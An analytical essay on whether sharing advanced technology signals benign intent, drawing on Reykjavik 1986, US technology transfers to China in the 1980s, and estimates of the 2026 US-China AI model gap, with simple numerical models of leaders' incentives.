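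Gorbachev's argument was a better reason to doubt the promise than to doubt Reagan's motives. The United States would have given up far less by sharing drilling equipment than by sharing a working missile shield. If the Americans thought the Soviet Union too hostile to be trusted with the equipment, they were unlikely to trust it with the shield. But refusing to sell equipment does not prove a wish to dominate. A government might withhold it to punish a particular policy and still be willing to share a defence that made both countries safer.

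Reagan also gave up nothing by making the promise. SDI was still at an early stage of research, so he had no shield to hand over, and a president who wanted military superiority could have made the same offer. Transferring a working shield would have ended the United States' advantage of being the only country with one, and it might have shown Soviet engineers how to get past it.

Reagan could not have made that transfer himself. His proposal barred both sides from deploying a defence until the ten years were over, at the end of 1996, almost eight years after he had to leave office. He joked with Gorbachev that they would meet again in Iceland when he was a very old man, each bringing his country's last missile. However sincere Reagan was, an unknown future president would have decided whether to share.

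After a break, Reagan returned with what he called his final offer. Both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing it permitted. The American record and the Soviet one, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), agree on these opening terms. The full text, given in the American record, ends by allowing either side to deploy defences afterwards unless they agreed otherwise. It contains no obligation to share them, though Reagan promised orally that afternoon to do so and had earlier talked about a treaty on sharing.

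Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to laboratories, starting at once. Jack Matlock, who worked for Reagan, later argued that this would have made little difference, because the research had so far to go. If he was right, Reagan refused a small concession while promising a large one in the future. But Reagan seems to have thought that the restriction would cripple the programme. Gorbachev could easily have seen the refusal as evidence that Reagan wouldn't keep his promise.

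Each man also thought his own good faith was obvious. When Reagan wondered whether the Soviets might want to build new missiles after ten years, Gorbachev told him not to suspect them of "evil designs". He said a country with such designs would not have proposed such deep cuts. This was an argument from costly signals, and it did not convince Reagan, just as the offer to share SDI did not convince Gorbachev. The meeting ended without a deal because they could not agree on the word "laboratories". The INF Treaty, which they signed fourteen months later, dealt with missiles that already existed.

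### Why the costly part came last

In 1946, American leaders offered to share the valuable technology only after the Soviet Union had accepted international control, and in 1986 only after both sides had got rid of their missiles. Stimson's plan also limited any exchange of technology to future discoveries. The delay made sense if the Soviets might cheat, but a United States that wanted dominance could have made all these offers, gained whatever trust they earned, and withdrawn before delivering.

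A country leading in AI could likewise promise to share its best models once a treaty was in force or inspectors were satisfied. China could easily respond as Gorbachev did, by asking why a country that restricts chip sales would give away the models that run on those chips.

But an AI leader has less excuse for delay. The United States could not have moved its atomic plants abroad in a week or shared a missile shield that did not exist, whereas the owner of a trained model can copy the weights to a rival within hours. A leader that still insisted on handing over the weights last would be doing so by choice, perhaps because it feared what the recipient would do with them.

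The Soviet responses are a poor guide to how a rival would react if the leader actually shared its technology. Molotov and Gorbachev were judging promises, and their reasons for doubt, such as the missing dates and the refusal to share lesser technology, would have been much weaker once the technology arrived. Stalin might have taken the knowledge and kept building his bomb, or he might have been surprised enough to reconsider. American technology transfers to China in the 1980s come closer to a test, because China received the technology.

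## What did American technology transfers to China in the 1980s signal?

In the 1980s the United States sold China some of the technology it had offered, including helicopters and advanced computers, and agreed to fit American radars to Chinese fighters. Washington did this mainly to strengthen China against the Soviet Union, so the sales were good evidence of which side it took in that conflict, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat China once the conflict ended.

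### From ground stations to fighter radars

Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, visited Beijing in January 1980, shortly after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. According to the State Department record of his meeting with Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, Brown distinguished arms, which the United States would not sell, from other military equipment, such as warning radar, which it might. Later that day he admitted to another official that the distinction wasn't clear. Everyone would agree that trucks were not arms, he said, but some radars were and others weren't. Deng said he would stop asking for F-15 and F-16 fighters, but he thought the scope of technology transfer was "too narrow".

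Brown did offer one substantial concession, a ground station to receive pictures from the Landsat survey satellites. China had waited more than a year for an answer (Setzekorn 2018, *Structural Dissonance*). The station was meant for geological exploration but had clear uses for military intelligence. That month the administration also announced that it would sell China non-lethal military equipment. The offers drew considerable criticism from Moscow and started a debate in Washington (Congressional Research Service 1981).

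In June 1981 Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in Beijing that the United States would consider selling weapons to China case by case. The announcement surprised his own officials. John Holdridge, who ran Asian policy at the State Department, recalled that Haig was supposed only to invite a Chinese general to Washington that autumn to hear the decision.

In 1983 the Reagan administration moved China from an export-control category of its own to Group V, which also contained Western European allies and non-aligned India. In June 1984, Reagan made China eligible to buy weapons through the Pentagon's foreign military sales programme. In 1985 the allies relaxed the controls they coordinated through COCOM, a committee that reviewed sensitive exports to communist countries. They agreed that each government could license 27 categories of goods for China without asking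 the others.

China bought 24 Black Hawk helicopters in 1985. In 1986 the US government approved Peace Pearl, a $550 million programme in which the American company Grumman would upgrade 50 Chinese F-8 interceptors by about 1995. The new radar would let pilots find and attack aircraft flying below them, which is difficult because the ground also reflects radar signals.

China received much less than these announcements suggest. Setzekorn reports that China had signed contracts for hundreds of millions of dollars of military equipment, but that the United States delivered under $90 million worth between 1982 and 1986, less than a sixth of the price of Peace Pearl alone.

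### What was safe to release?

American officials wanted China to be strong enough to worry Moscow but too weak to threaten the United States or its friends in Asia. In June 1981 Reagan set a rough limit on technology with both civilian and military uses. China could have about twice what the Soviet Union had been able to buy before it invaded Afghanistan.

The White House's *Munitions/Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1981) added rules for weapons in September. Officials had to minimise the risks in four "special mission areas": nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare and intelligence gathering. No transfer was allowed to significantly improve China's ability to attack or project power abroad. If a request would strengthen China's conventional defences, officials could consider selling complete weapons and letting China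 help produce them. If the purpose was less clearly defensive, they would first consider components and technical assistance.

These rules left room for argument. The administration later approved the sale of Mark 46 torpedoes, although anti-submarine warfare was one of the four sensitive areas. Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, said afterwards that the United States had offered only weapons that "could only be applicable against the Soviet Union", including the F-8 upgrade. But the F-8, an interceptor, could also shoot down Taiwanese fighters. The Heritage Foundation's *The Dilemma of U.S. Arms Sales to Beijing* warned in 1985 that a proposed package of naval weapons would worry Japan and South Korea and undermine the American commitment to Taiwan.

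In July 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in Technology Transfer to China* recommended dropping the "two times" rule because it had caused confusion. A multiple is easy to apply to a computer's speed but hard to apply to a torpedo. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to add air superiority and power projection to the list of sensitive areas, and to scrutinize any request for advanced production technology especially closely.

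China most wanted production technology. Brown told Carter in April 1980 that the Chinese were much more interested in acquiring technology, while the Americans were emphasising finished products. A leader in AI faces a similar choice between sharing a model's weights and sharing the methods for training the next one.

### Quarrels in Washington

Departments also disagreed about how far to go. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to modernise the Chinese army as a check on the Soviet Union. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed a military relationship with China, and Brown was initially doubtful.

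*NSC 00012 June 4, 1981 (2)* (1981), meeting minutes held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, shows that the arguments continued under Reagan. Haig complained that the Carter administration had made promises to China that the bureaucracy wouldn't carry out. Licences for computers to process a census had been held up for 18 months, and one for a hospital scanner in Beijing for more than two years. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige said his side had deliberately made the new arms guidance vague, because Pentagon staff had found ways to block sales when earlier rules were loosened. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to judge each weapon separately, and warned that the Soviets had turned technology from past transfers into a "rattlesnake". Haig later accused the Joint Chiefs of using "veto after veto" to cause delays.

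These delays made American intentions harder to read. Two days before the meeting, a Chinese diplomat had visited the State Department to ask about the scanner and the census computers. He also complained that the United States was the only COCOM member still blocking the sale of a Japanese computer. A suspicious official in Beijing could have concluded that Washington wanted to keep China backward. But Admiral Bobby Inman of the CIA told his colleagues that officials had been slow because they feared the Soviet Union would be next to get whatever they approved for China.

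### Alignment is not restraint

A technology transfer can signal alignment, meaning that the leading state sides with the recipient against a third state. It can also signal restraint, meaning that the leading state won't use its power against the recipient.

| | Alignment | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient wants to know | Will the leader help me against our common enemy? | Will the leader leave me alone when it could subordinate me? |
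| Who would find the signal too costly | A leader that hopes to make a deal with the enemy | A leader that hopes to dominate the recipient |
| Example from the 1980s | Selling China technology that Moscow could not have | Ending arms sales to Taiwan (which the United States did not do) |

The American transfers mostly signaled alignment. Brown told Deng that China could have the Landsat equipment but the Soviet Union could not. The Michigan Daily's *U.S. will sell arms to China, Haig says* (1981) reported that Haig spoke of the need to confront Soviet expansion when he announced the opening to arms sales.

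The transfers were fairly credible evidence of American alignment with China. Peng (2020), in *Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter*, finds that the Carter administration wavered between preserving détente with Moscow and using China to put pressure on the Soviets. Beijing therefore had reason to fear that the Americans would settle with the Soviet Union and leave China exposed. Arming China made such a settlement harder, so a government planning one would have been less willing to supply the arms. An assessment quoted by Taiwan Today argued that arms sales to Beijing would also signal to America's Asian allies that Washington would put China first if forced to choose.

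But a shared enemy makes it harder for a leader to prove its restraint, because a leader that wants to dominate the recipient also gains by strengthening it against that enemy. In the earlier numerical example, a dominance-seeking leader valued its lead at 10 and the rival's trust at 6, so it would refuse to give up more than 0.6 of its lead. Suppose arming the rival against a third state is worth another 5. The dominance seeker now gains 11 from the gift, so it would hand over its entire lead. The rival would learn that the leader feared the third state, but not what the leader would do after that state was beaten.

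The limits on the transfers showed that Washington still regarded China as a possible opponent. Meijer (2015), in *Balancing Conflicting Security Interests*, shows that American officials wanted to use China against Moscow, but also to avoid improving its ability to attack the United States or its friends in Asia. In 1980, when Zhang Aiping, who oversaw Chinese defence research, assumed that the Americans had come to help develop China's military, Brown replied that it was "not U.S. policy or intention to build up Chinese military capabilities", according to the State Department. A benign but cautious government would have set similar limits, so they didn't show that Washington was hostile.

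### How far was Beijing persuaded?

For Chinese leaders, Taiwan was the clearest test of American restraint. According to the State Department, Vice Premier Geng Biao told Brown in January 1980 that continued arms sales to the island might force China to fight a war for it. At the June 1981 meeting, Reagan's officials discussed arms for Taiwan alongside technology for China, and Reagan said he didn't see why he had to consult Beijing about the island.

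The two governments reached a compromise in August 1982. The United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but it assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to a date for ending them. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* reproduces both texts. The promise would have signaled restraint if the United States had kept to it strictly, but without an end date the reductions were easy to postpone.

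Two weeks later the Communist Party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, told a party congress that China would never attach itself to any big power. This became known as its independent foreign policy. *The Lessons of Coalition Politics* (Pollack, 1984) describes how Beijing had again begun to call the United States a "hegemonic power" and to criticise its military presence in Korea. In October 1982 China opened talks with the Soviet Union at the level of vice ministers.

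Pollack gives several reasons for the change. Chinese leaders thought the United States was inconsistent and unwilling to keep its commitments on Taiwan and technology. They disagreed with American policy in the Third World, and they wanted a calmer international environment so they could concentrate on the economy. They also thought the Soviet threat was less pressing than in the late 1970s, which made American help against it less valuable.

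The transfers are an imperfect test of whether sharing technology reassures a rival, because China had received so little by 1982. Like the atomic proposals and Reagan's missile shield, they were still mostly promises. Relations improved in 1983, when the United States relaxed its export controls, and some of the larger sales followed. But according to Pollack, China was trying to protect its access to trade and technology, which it would have wanted whether or not it trusted the United States. Peng goes further, arguing that Deng cooperated against the Soviet Union mainly to acquire Western technology, which he wanted partly for a military advantage over Taiwan. If so, China's interest in the technology is poor evidence that the transfers reassured it.

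Moscow may have taken the signal more seriously than Beijing did. Soviet officials warned of an emerging alliance between the United States, China and Japan. Pollack considers these fears highly exaggerated but notes that they gave Moscow a convenient justification for continuing its military build-up in Asia. Because that build-up threatened China, a sale meant to make China safer could also have helped Moscow justify increasing the threat.

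### What the end in 1989 taught China

The relationship had weakened well before 1989. In 1987 American officials learned that Iran had tested Silkworm anti-ship missiles bought from China, which could threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf. Weinberger wrote to Zhang Aiping, by then defence minister, asking for help to stop the sales. But Setzekorn points out that Zhang had no control over the arms company, which the Chinese military had founded and Deng's son-in-law ran. That spring China also cancelled an American naval visit to Shanghai, and American diplomats couldn't find out who had made the decision. A deputy chief of staff of the Chinese navy was surprised to hear of the cancellation when they asked him about it. Even a convincing American gesture might therefore have failed to influence the people who decided Chinese policy.

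On 4 June 1989 Chinese troops killed large numbers of people while clearing protesters from the area around Tiananmen Square. The next day President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military visits. Work on Peace Pearl stopped. Washington later let some of it resume, but China withdrew in 1990 as the cost rose. China kept its Black Hawks but lost its American supply of spare parts.

By then the original reason for the sales was also disappearing. Mikhail Gorbachev had visited Beijing in May 1989 and restored normal relations between China and the Soviet Union. The United States no longer needed China as much and had less to lose by punishing it.

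When the United States stopped the sales, Chinese leaders learned that they could suddenly lose access to American technology because of how they governed their own country, even if contracts had already been signed. Stopping the sales didn't prove that the United States had been hostile all along, because a benign government would also have hesitated to arm soldiers who had just fired on civilians.

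They also learned which kinds of help last. China kept the knowledge its engineers had gained but lost upgrades and spare parts that still needed American approval. This would give China a reason to want AI model weights or, better still, training methods. It might see access alone to American models as a way to make it dependent on the United States.

### Did the transfers strengthen a future rival?

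Some of the officials who ran the policy expected this criticism. The Joint Chiefs warned in 1983 that the most important effects on China's armed forces would not appear until around the turn of the century, when the combined effect of many technologies could pose serious threats to the United States and its allies. Peng, writing with hindsight, similarly concludes that China's pursuit of advanced technology in these years helped lead to later confrontations.

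The weapons probably did little damage. The United States delivered few of them, and Setzekorn concludes that the military relationship had few lasting effects on either side. The collision of a Chinese F-8 with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001 showed how completely the relationship had changed, but China had dropped the American upgrade for that type of aircraft in 1990. The computers, production equipment and training are harder to judge, because their benefits to Chinese industry would not appear in a list of weapons, and China also learned from Europe, Russia and its own research.

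American equipment can't have added much to the burden on the Soviet Union, although the transfers are usually defended as helping to contain it. Haig told the June 1981 meeting that China tied down 52 Soviet divisions, a quarter of the Soviet army, but those divisions were there before the United States had delivered any weapons. The Joint Chiefs also expected no Chinese military advance over the next two decades that would appreciably change the balance with the Soviet Union.

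The political relationship did more. Pollack credits it with making China less isolated and Soviet intimidation less likely, while China's general support for American forces in the western Pacific helped limit the number the United States needed there. The transfers were part of what the United States gave in return for that relationship. They seem to have served their purpose at the time and to have done the United States only modest harm, at least in weapons. The Joint Chiefs knowingly accepted some added risk because they thought the Soviet threat was worse.

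### What is missing today

The United States and China no longer share a powerful enemy. American officials could justify selling radars to China in 1986 by pointing to the Soviet air force, but they would have no comparable reason to give China an advanced AI model. Sharing one would therefore be better evidence of restraint, since Beijing couldn't attribute it to American fear of another country, but it would also be much harder to defend in Washington.

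The capability gap is also smaller in AI than it was in the 1980s. After an American inspection tour in 1980, General William Odom wrote that Chinese production technology had "stagnated at the level provided by the USSR in the 1950s". The Joint Chiefs thought that even with much better access to American technology, China would need until the mid-1990s to improve its defences substantially. The United States could therefore share a great deal and remain far ahead, so sharing was safe for a nervous benign leader and required little sacrifice from one that sought dominance. In AI, the Commerce Department's 2026 estimate put a leading Chinese model only about eight months behind. Giving China the best American model could remove most of that lead for a while, so it would require a greater sacrifice from the United States and reveal more about its intentions.

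Terrorists and other non-state actors are the closest thing the United States and China now have to a common enemy in AI, and in May Scott Bessent proposed talks on keeping powerful models away from them. If the United States shared a model for detecting these groups' cyberattacks, China would learn that Washington feared the groups, but it would still have to guess what Washington planned to do with its other models.

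## Is sharing too cheap to reassure if the capability will soon leak anyway?

An eight-month gap makes an American model a valuable gift to China, but it also suggests that China could build something as good on its own within a year. Capabilities also spread when researchers publish their methods, staff change jobs, or outsiders steal models or train copies on the models' answers. A leader that expects to lose its lead soon would give up little by sharing its capabilities, so one that seeks dominance might share them just to look harmless.

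### What a gift costs when the lead is temporary

A leader that shares a capability gives up the value of its lead for the time the lead would otherwise have lasted. In the running example, the whole lead is worth 10 to a dominance-seeking leader and 3 to a benign one, while the rival's trust is worth 6 and 5 respectively. Those figures assumed that the lead would last as long as the leader kept its models to itself. If the rival would eventually get the capability some other way, the leader would enjoy only a fraction *f* of the lead's value before then. A dominance seeker that shares everything therefore gives up 10*f*, and a benign leader gives up 3*f*.

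If only a quarter of the lead's value still lies ahead (*f* = 0.25), a dominance seeker that shares loses 2.5 and gains trust worth 6, while a benign leader loses 0.75 and gains trust worth 5. Both share, so the rival learns nothing about which type it faces. The rival can tell them apart only if the dominance seeker's loss, 10*f*, is at least 6, which means at least 60% of the lead's value must still lie ahead. If the leader shares only 80% of what it has, the lead must be more durable, with *f* at least 0.75.

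The leader can't know *f* in advance, but sharing can still signal benign intent when an early leak is likely. Suppose the leader thinks an early leak, which would make *f* a quarter, is as likely as the lead lasting in full. A dominance seeker would then lose 6.25 on average by sharing, just enough to deter it. If the chance of an early leak rises above about 53%, both types share, and sharing no longer distinguishes them.

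How much the leader sacrifices by sharing depends on how long it expects its lead to last, and the rival has to guess that forecast. If Washington expected its lead to last and Beijing expected to close the gap within weeks, Washington could make what it considered a huge sacrifice and Beijing would think it had given up little.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Up to about the start of 2026, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

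A later estimate by Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Even the four-month estimate depends on how the gap is measured. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which would take nearly seven months to close at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen since late 2024. The scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, is 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and its GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored 158. Kimi K2.6 could therefore be level with GPT-5.5 or eight months behind it.

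The Commerce Department's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then uses the difference to calculate the model's chance of solving the task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. On this scale, if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

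DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public test of software repairs, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private test is probably the better measure of the gap.

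Results from the summer suggest a somewhat smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

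Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

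Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When given 41 known software flaws to turn into working attacks, it never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best American models did in 20 cases on average. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that "the months are denser now" because each one brings more progress than it used to.

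Some headlines give the gap as a percentage instead.

- Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in April.
- Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

Stanford's earlier figure was lower than that record, so the figures can't all be measuring the same thing. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long delay, because good models all score near the top of an easy test. DeepSeek's model scored within about three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, although CAISI placed it eight months behind.

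The gap may also grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying American models' answers could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The independent tests suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months, and the shorter estimates rely more on public benchmarks and developers' own results.

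### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates compare models that outsiders could test, but laboratories also hold unreleased models. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives an example from the spring. Kimi K2.6 came out about two and a half months after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on one index. But Anthropic already had Mythos running internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi within weeks of finishing it. The commenter thought this difference in release timing alone widened the true gap to about six months. In July only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

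A leader that shares a model it has been selling for six months may be giving away something its rival has nearly matched, while its real lead lies in models it hasn't released. Sharing an unreleased model would give up far more of that lead. But the rival knows least about unreleased models, so it would struggle to judge how much the leader had given up.

### What are eight months worth?

Whether a lag of this size leaves enough to give up depends on when a lead is most valuable. Suppose the 10 that the dominance seeker gains from having the model alone is spread evenly over two years. If the rival would have caught up after eight months, sharing on the first day gives up a third of the total, or 3.3. Sharing reveals nothing unless the dominance seeker would lose at least 6 by doing it, so in this case both types share. But a new model may be worth most at the start, when nobody has prepared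 for it. The table shows what the dominance seeker would lose by sharing if the value of having the model alone halved every six months, or every three.

| Rival would otherwise catch up after | Value spread evenly over two years | Value halves every six months | Value halves every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 8 months | 3.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
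| 14 months | 5.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

The answer depends heavily on the disputed benchmarks. With CAISI's figure of eight months, the gift is barely informative in the middle column and clearly informative in the last, but with DeepSeek's two months it is uninformative in every column. An American official who believed CAISI and a Chinese official who believed DeepSeek could therefore disagree about whether the same transfer was a sacrifice at all.

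*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* implies that a short lead is worth very little. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society, thinks the gap between the two countries is only two or three months and that any advantage based on software is temporary. He adds that the American military can take over a year to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that it used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations in Iran. If armed forces are that slow, a rival may match a model before they start using it.

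If Graylin is right, though, China has little to fear from the American lead and doesn't need much reassurance. China has much more to fear if a few months of sole access to a powerful model would be enough to dominate a rival. Those months would then be worth nearly the whole 10 to a dominance seeker, so giving them up would be a large sacrifice. The leakage objection is therefore strongest when reassurance matters least. That makes the objection less worrying, but only if both governments agree about which case they are in.

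Graylin's argument is harder to apply to cyberweapons. An intelligence agency could use a model to break into networks long before an army had certified it for planning battles, so even a short lead in cyberweapons might be worth having.

### Sharing early, and sharing what spreads slowly

A leader gives up more by sharing sooner. In the middle column, where the rival would catch up after eight months, a dominance seeker gives up 6.0 by sharing on the day the model is finished but only 2.3 by sharing four months later, because by then it has already gained most of the value. A recipient should therefore consider how early the leader shared. A benign leader might delay to test the model for dangerous behaviour, but its gift would still be weaker evidence of its intentions.

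The leader can also share things that spread more slowly than a finished model's abilities. Good results show other laboratories that something is possible, and often roughly how to do it. Learning to train such a model reliably takes longer, because some of the skill comes from failed experiments and the judgement of experienced staff. If China needed two years to work out a method on its own, the dominance seeker would lose the full 10 by sharing it, even with value spread evenly over two years.

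Graylin disagrees about know-how, which he argues is almost impossible to keep secret. He notes that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. He may be right about ideas that can be published. Computing power is a firmer example of an advantage that won't soon leak, because nobody can copy a chip by reading about it, and the forecast of a nine-month gap rests partly on China's difficulty in getting chips. Giving up an advantage in chips would therefore be a bigger sacrifice for the leader.

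The strongest reply is that a leader keeps building new models, so a leak ends the advantage of one model without ending the lead. Since 2023, Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, but the United States has stayed ahead because it kept building better ones. If a leader gave its rival every new model on completion, it would give up the whole lead for as long as it kept doing so, and *f* would be close to 1. A single gift gives up much less. But, as before, a leader seeking dominance could keep sharing until it built the model that mattered, then withhold that one.

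### Could refusing a cheap gift look hostile?

When a leader gives up almost nothing by sharing, both benign leaders and dominance seekers gain from it, so a leader that still refuses looks odd. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is benign, and suppose benign leaders share 90% of the time and dominance seekers 70%. Seeing the leader share raises the rival's estimate only to 46%, but seeing it refuse lowers the estimate to 18%, so sharing would do little to win trust and refusing would do real damage.

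These numbers apply only if sharing is normal, and it isn't. American officials in 2026 routinely refused to share their best technology, so Beijing had little reason to read much into one more refusal. The risk of looking hostile would grow only if a leader began sharing and then stopped.

A benign leader also has good reason to keep a lead that will soon end. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four months of repairs may matter a great deal to a hospital or a power company. A rival that understood this would not take a refusal to share as proof that the leader wants to dominate, particularly if the leader offered to help repair the rival's systems in the meantime.

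### Does publishing weights for everyone reassure anyone?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives its country's rivals the same copy everyone else gets. In one respect, the country gives up more this way than through a private transfer, because it also loses its advantage over every other country. Having the weights makes a rival a little safer, whatever the publisher intended.

Publication is a weak signal to a particular rival because the decision usually belongs to a company, which has its own reasons. Graylin says that Alibaba published its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud services, while DeepSeek published to attract researchers and MiniMax to build a following among developers. He attributes Chinese openness to competition between firms, though he concedes that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. The House Homeland Security Committee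 (2026) instead calls Chinese openness a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent.

Commercial gains, like the common enemy of the 1980s, give a dominance seeker another reason to share. If publishing brings it customers and influence worth 4, on top of trust worth 6, it gains 10 and will publish its whole lead even if that lead was likely to last. The rival can't tell which benefit persuaded the dominance seeker to publish.

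AISI has consistently found that the most capable models in its tests are closed. Developers seem to think that publishing a model is good business if it is slightly behind the best, but too expensive if it is the best. If a leading government arranged for its strongest model to be published as soon as it was finished, commercial motives would therefore be a poor explanation, and the rival would have more reason to look for another.

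### China's second thoughts about openness

China's conduct in 2026 suggests that governments think they lose something of value by giving models away. In July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The officials discussed both closed and more open models, including some not yet released, and whether to make leaking or stealing AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two of the three unnamed sources said that the scope was undecided and that any limits might apply only to future models.

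In May, a group of Chinese legal experts outlined one possible system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model abroad, but not those that let foreigners use one through a website or an app. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to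 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption fits the leakage objection, since there is no point in guarding what everyone has, but the rest of the draft conflicts with it. China's rival, the United States, already had better models, and Chinese companies had spent more than a year giving theirs away. Chinese officials still thought the next ones were worth protecting. Their motives were probably mixed. Two of the sources tied the July talks to fear of Mythos, and a government may also want controls to bargain with. But neither Washington nor Beijing would go to this much trouble to slow the spread if its leaders thought every capability was about to spread anyway.

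Controls of this kind would also make later openness easier to interpret. As long as Chinese companies can publish as they like, a new set of weights mostly reflects a company's business plan. If a ministry had to approve the release of a frontier model, its approval would be an act of the state, and an American observer could reasonably ask why Beijing had allowed the release. But if the simplified licences became a formality, the observer would learn little more than before.

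## What does a stolen model reveal about the state it was stolen from?

A rival that steals a model gets the same weights it could have received as a gift, and the leader's advantage shrinks just as much. But the rival learns almost nothing about whether the leader is benign, because the leader did not choose to share the model.

Suppose again that the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is benign. If its spies succeed against 30% of each type, then among 100 such leaders they would steal from 12 benign ones and 18 dominance seekers. Benign leaders make up 12 of those 30 victims, which is still 40%. The likelihood ratio is 1, because the theft is equally probable whichever type the leader is. In the earlier example of a gift, benign leaders always shared and dominance seekers shared half the time, so the ratio was 2 and the rival's estimate rose to 57%.

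The theft of a model is not evidence of a state's benign intent, because its government didn't choose to give the model up. This is true even if the theft reduces the state's lead by more than any gift a nervous government would make.

The theft gives the thief no new reason to trust the victim, but the victim can learn about the thief, which chose to steal. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is benign, and that a benign but frightened state would steal the model 60% of the time and a hostile one 90% of the time. After discovering the theft, the victim should lower its estimate of the chance that the rival is benign to 31%.

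### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states use to judge one another into signals and indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that an actor can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap", whereas indices are too costly, or too closely tied to what the actor is, to fake. A speech about peace is a signal, and the range of a country's bombers is an index. The "costly signal" of modern game theory is closer to Jervis's index than to his signal.

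Jervis also counted intercepted private messages as indices, since their writers were not trying to impress whoever intercepted them. A thief can learn about intentions mainly from private records like these. A thief that copies only a model's weights gets a general-purpose system that either type of leader might have built. If it also copies the training data, test results and internal memos, it may find out what the developers wanted the model to do.

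Suppose 80% of dominance-seeking leaders and 40% of benign ones have files containing plans for using AI to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Benign leaders have such plans because their officers prepare for wars they don't want. A thief that finds these plans should lower its estimate that the leader is benign from 40% to 25%. A thief that searches everything and finds none should raise it to 67%. It learns more from this search than it would have from the gift above, because the leader doesn't choose what the thief takes. In practice, the thief can rarely be sure that it has searched everything.

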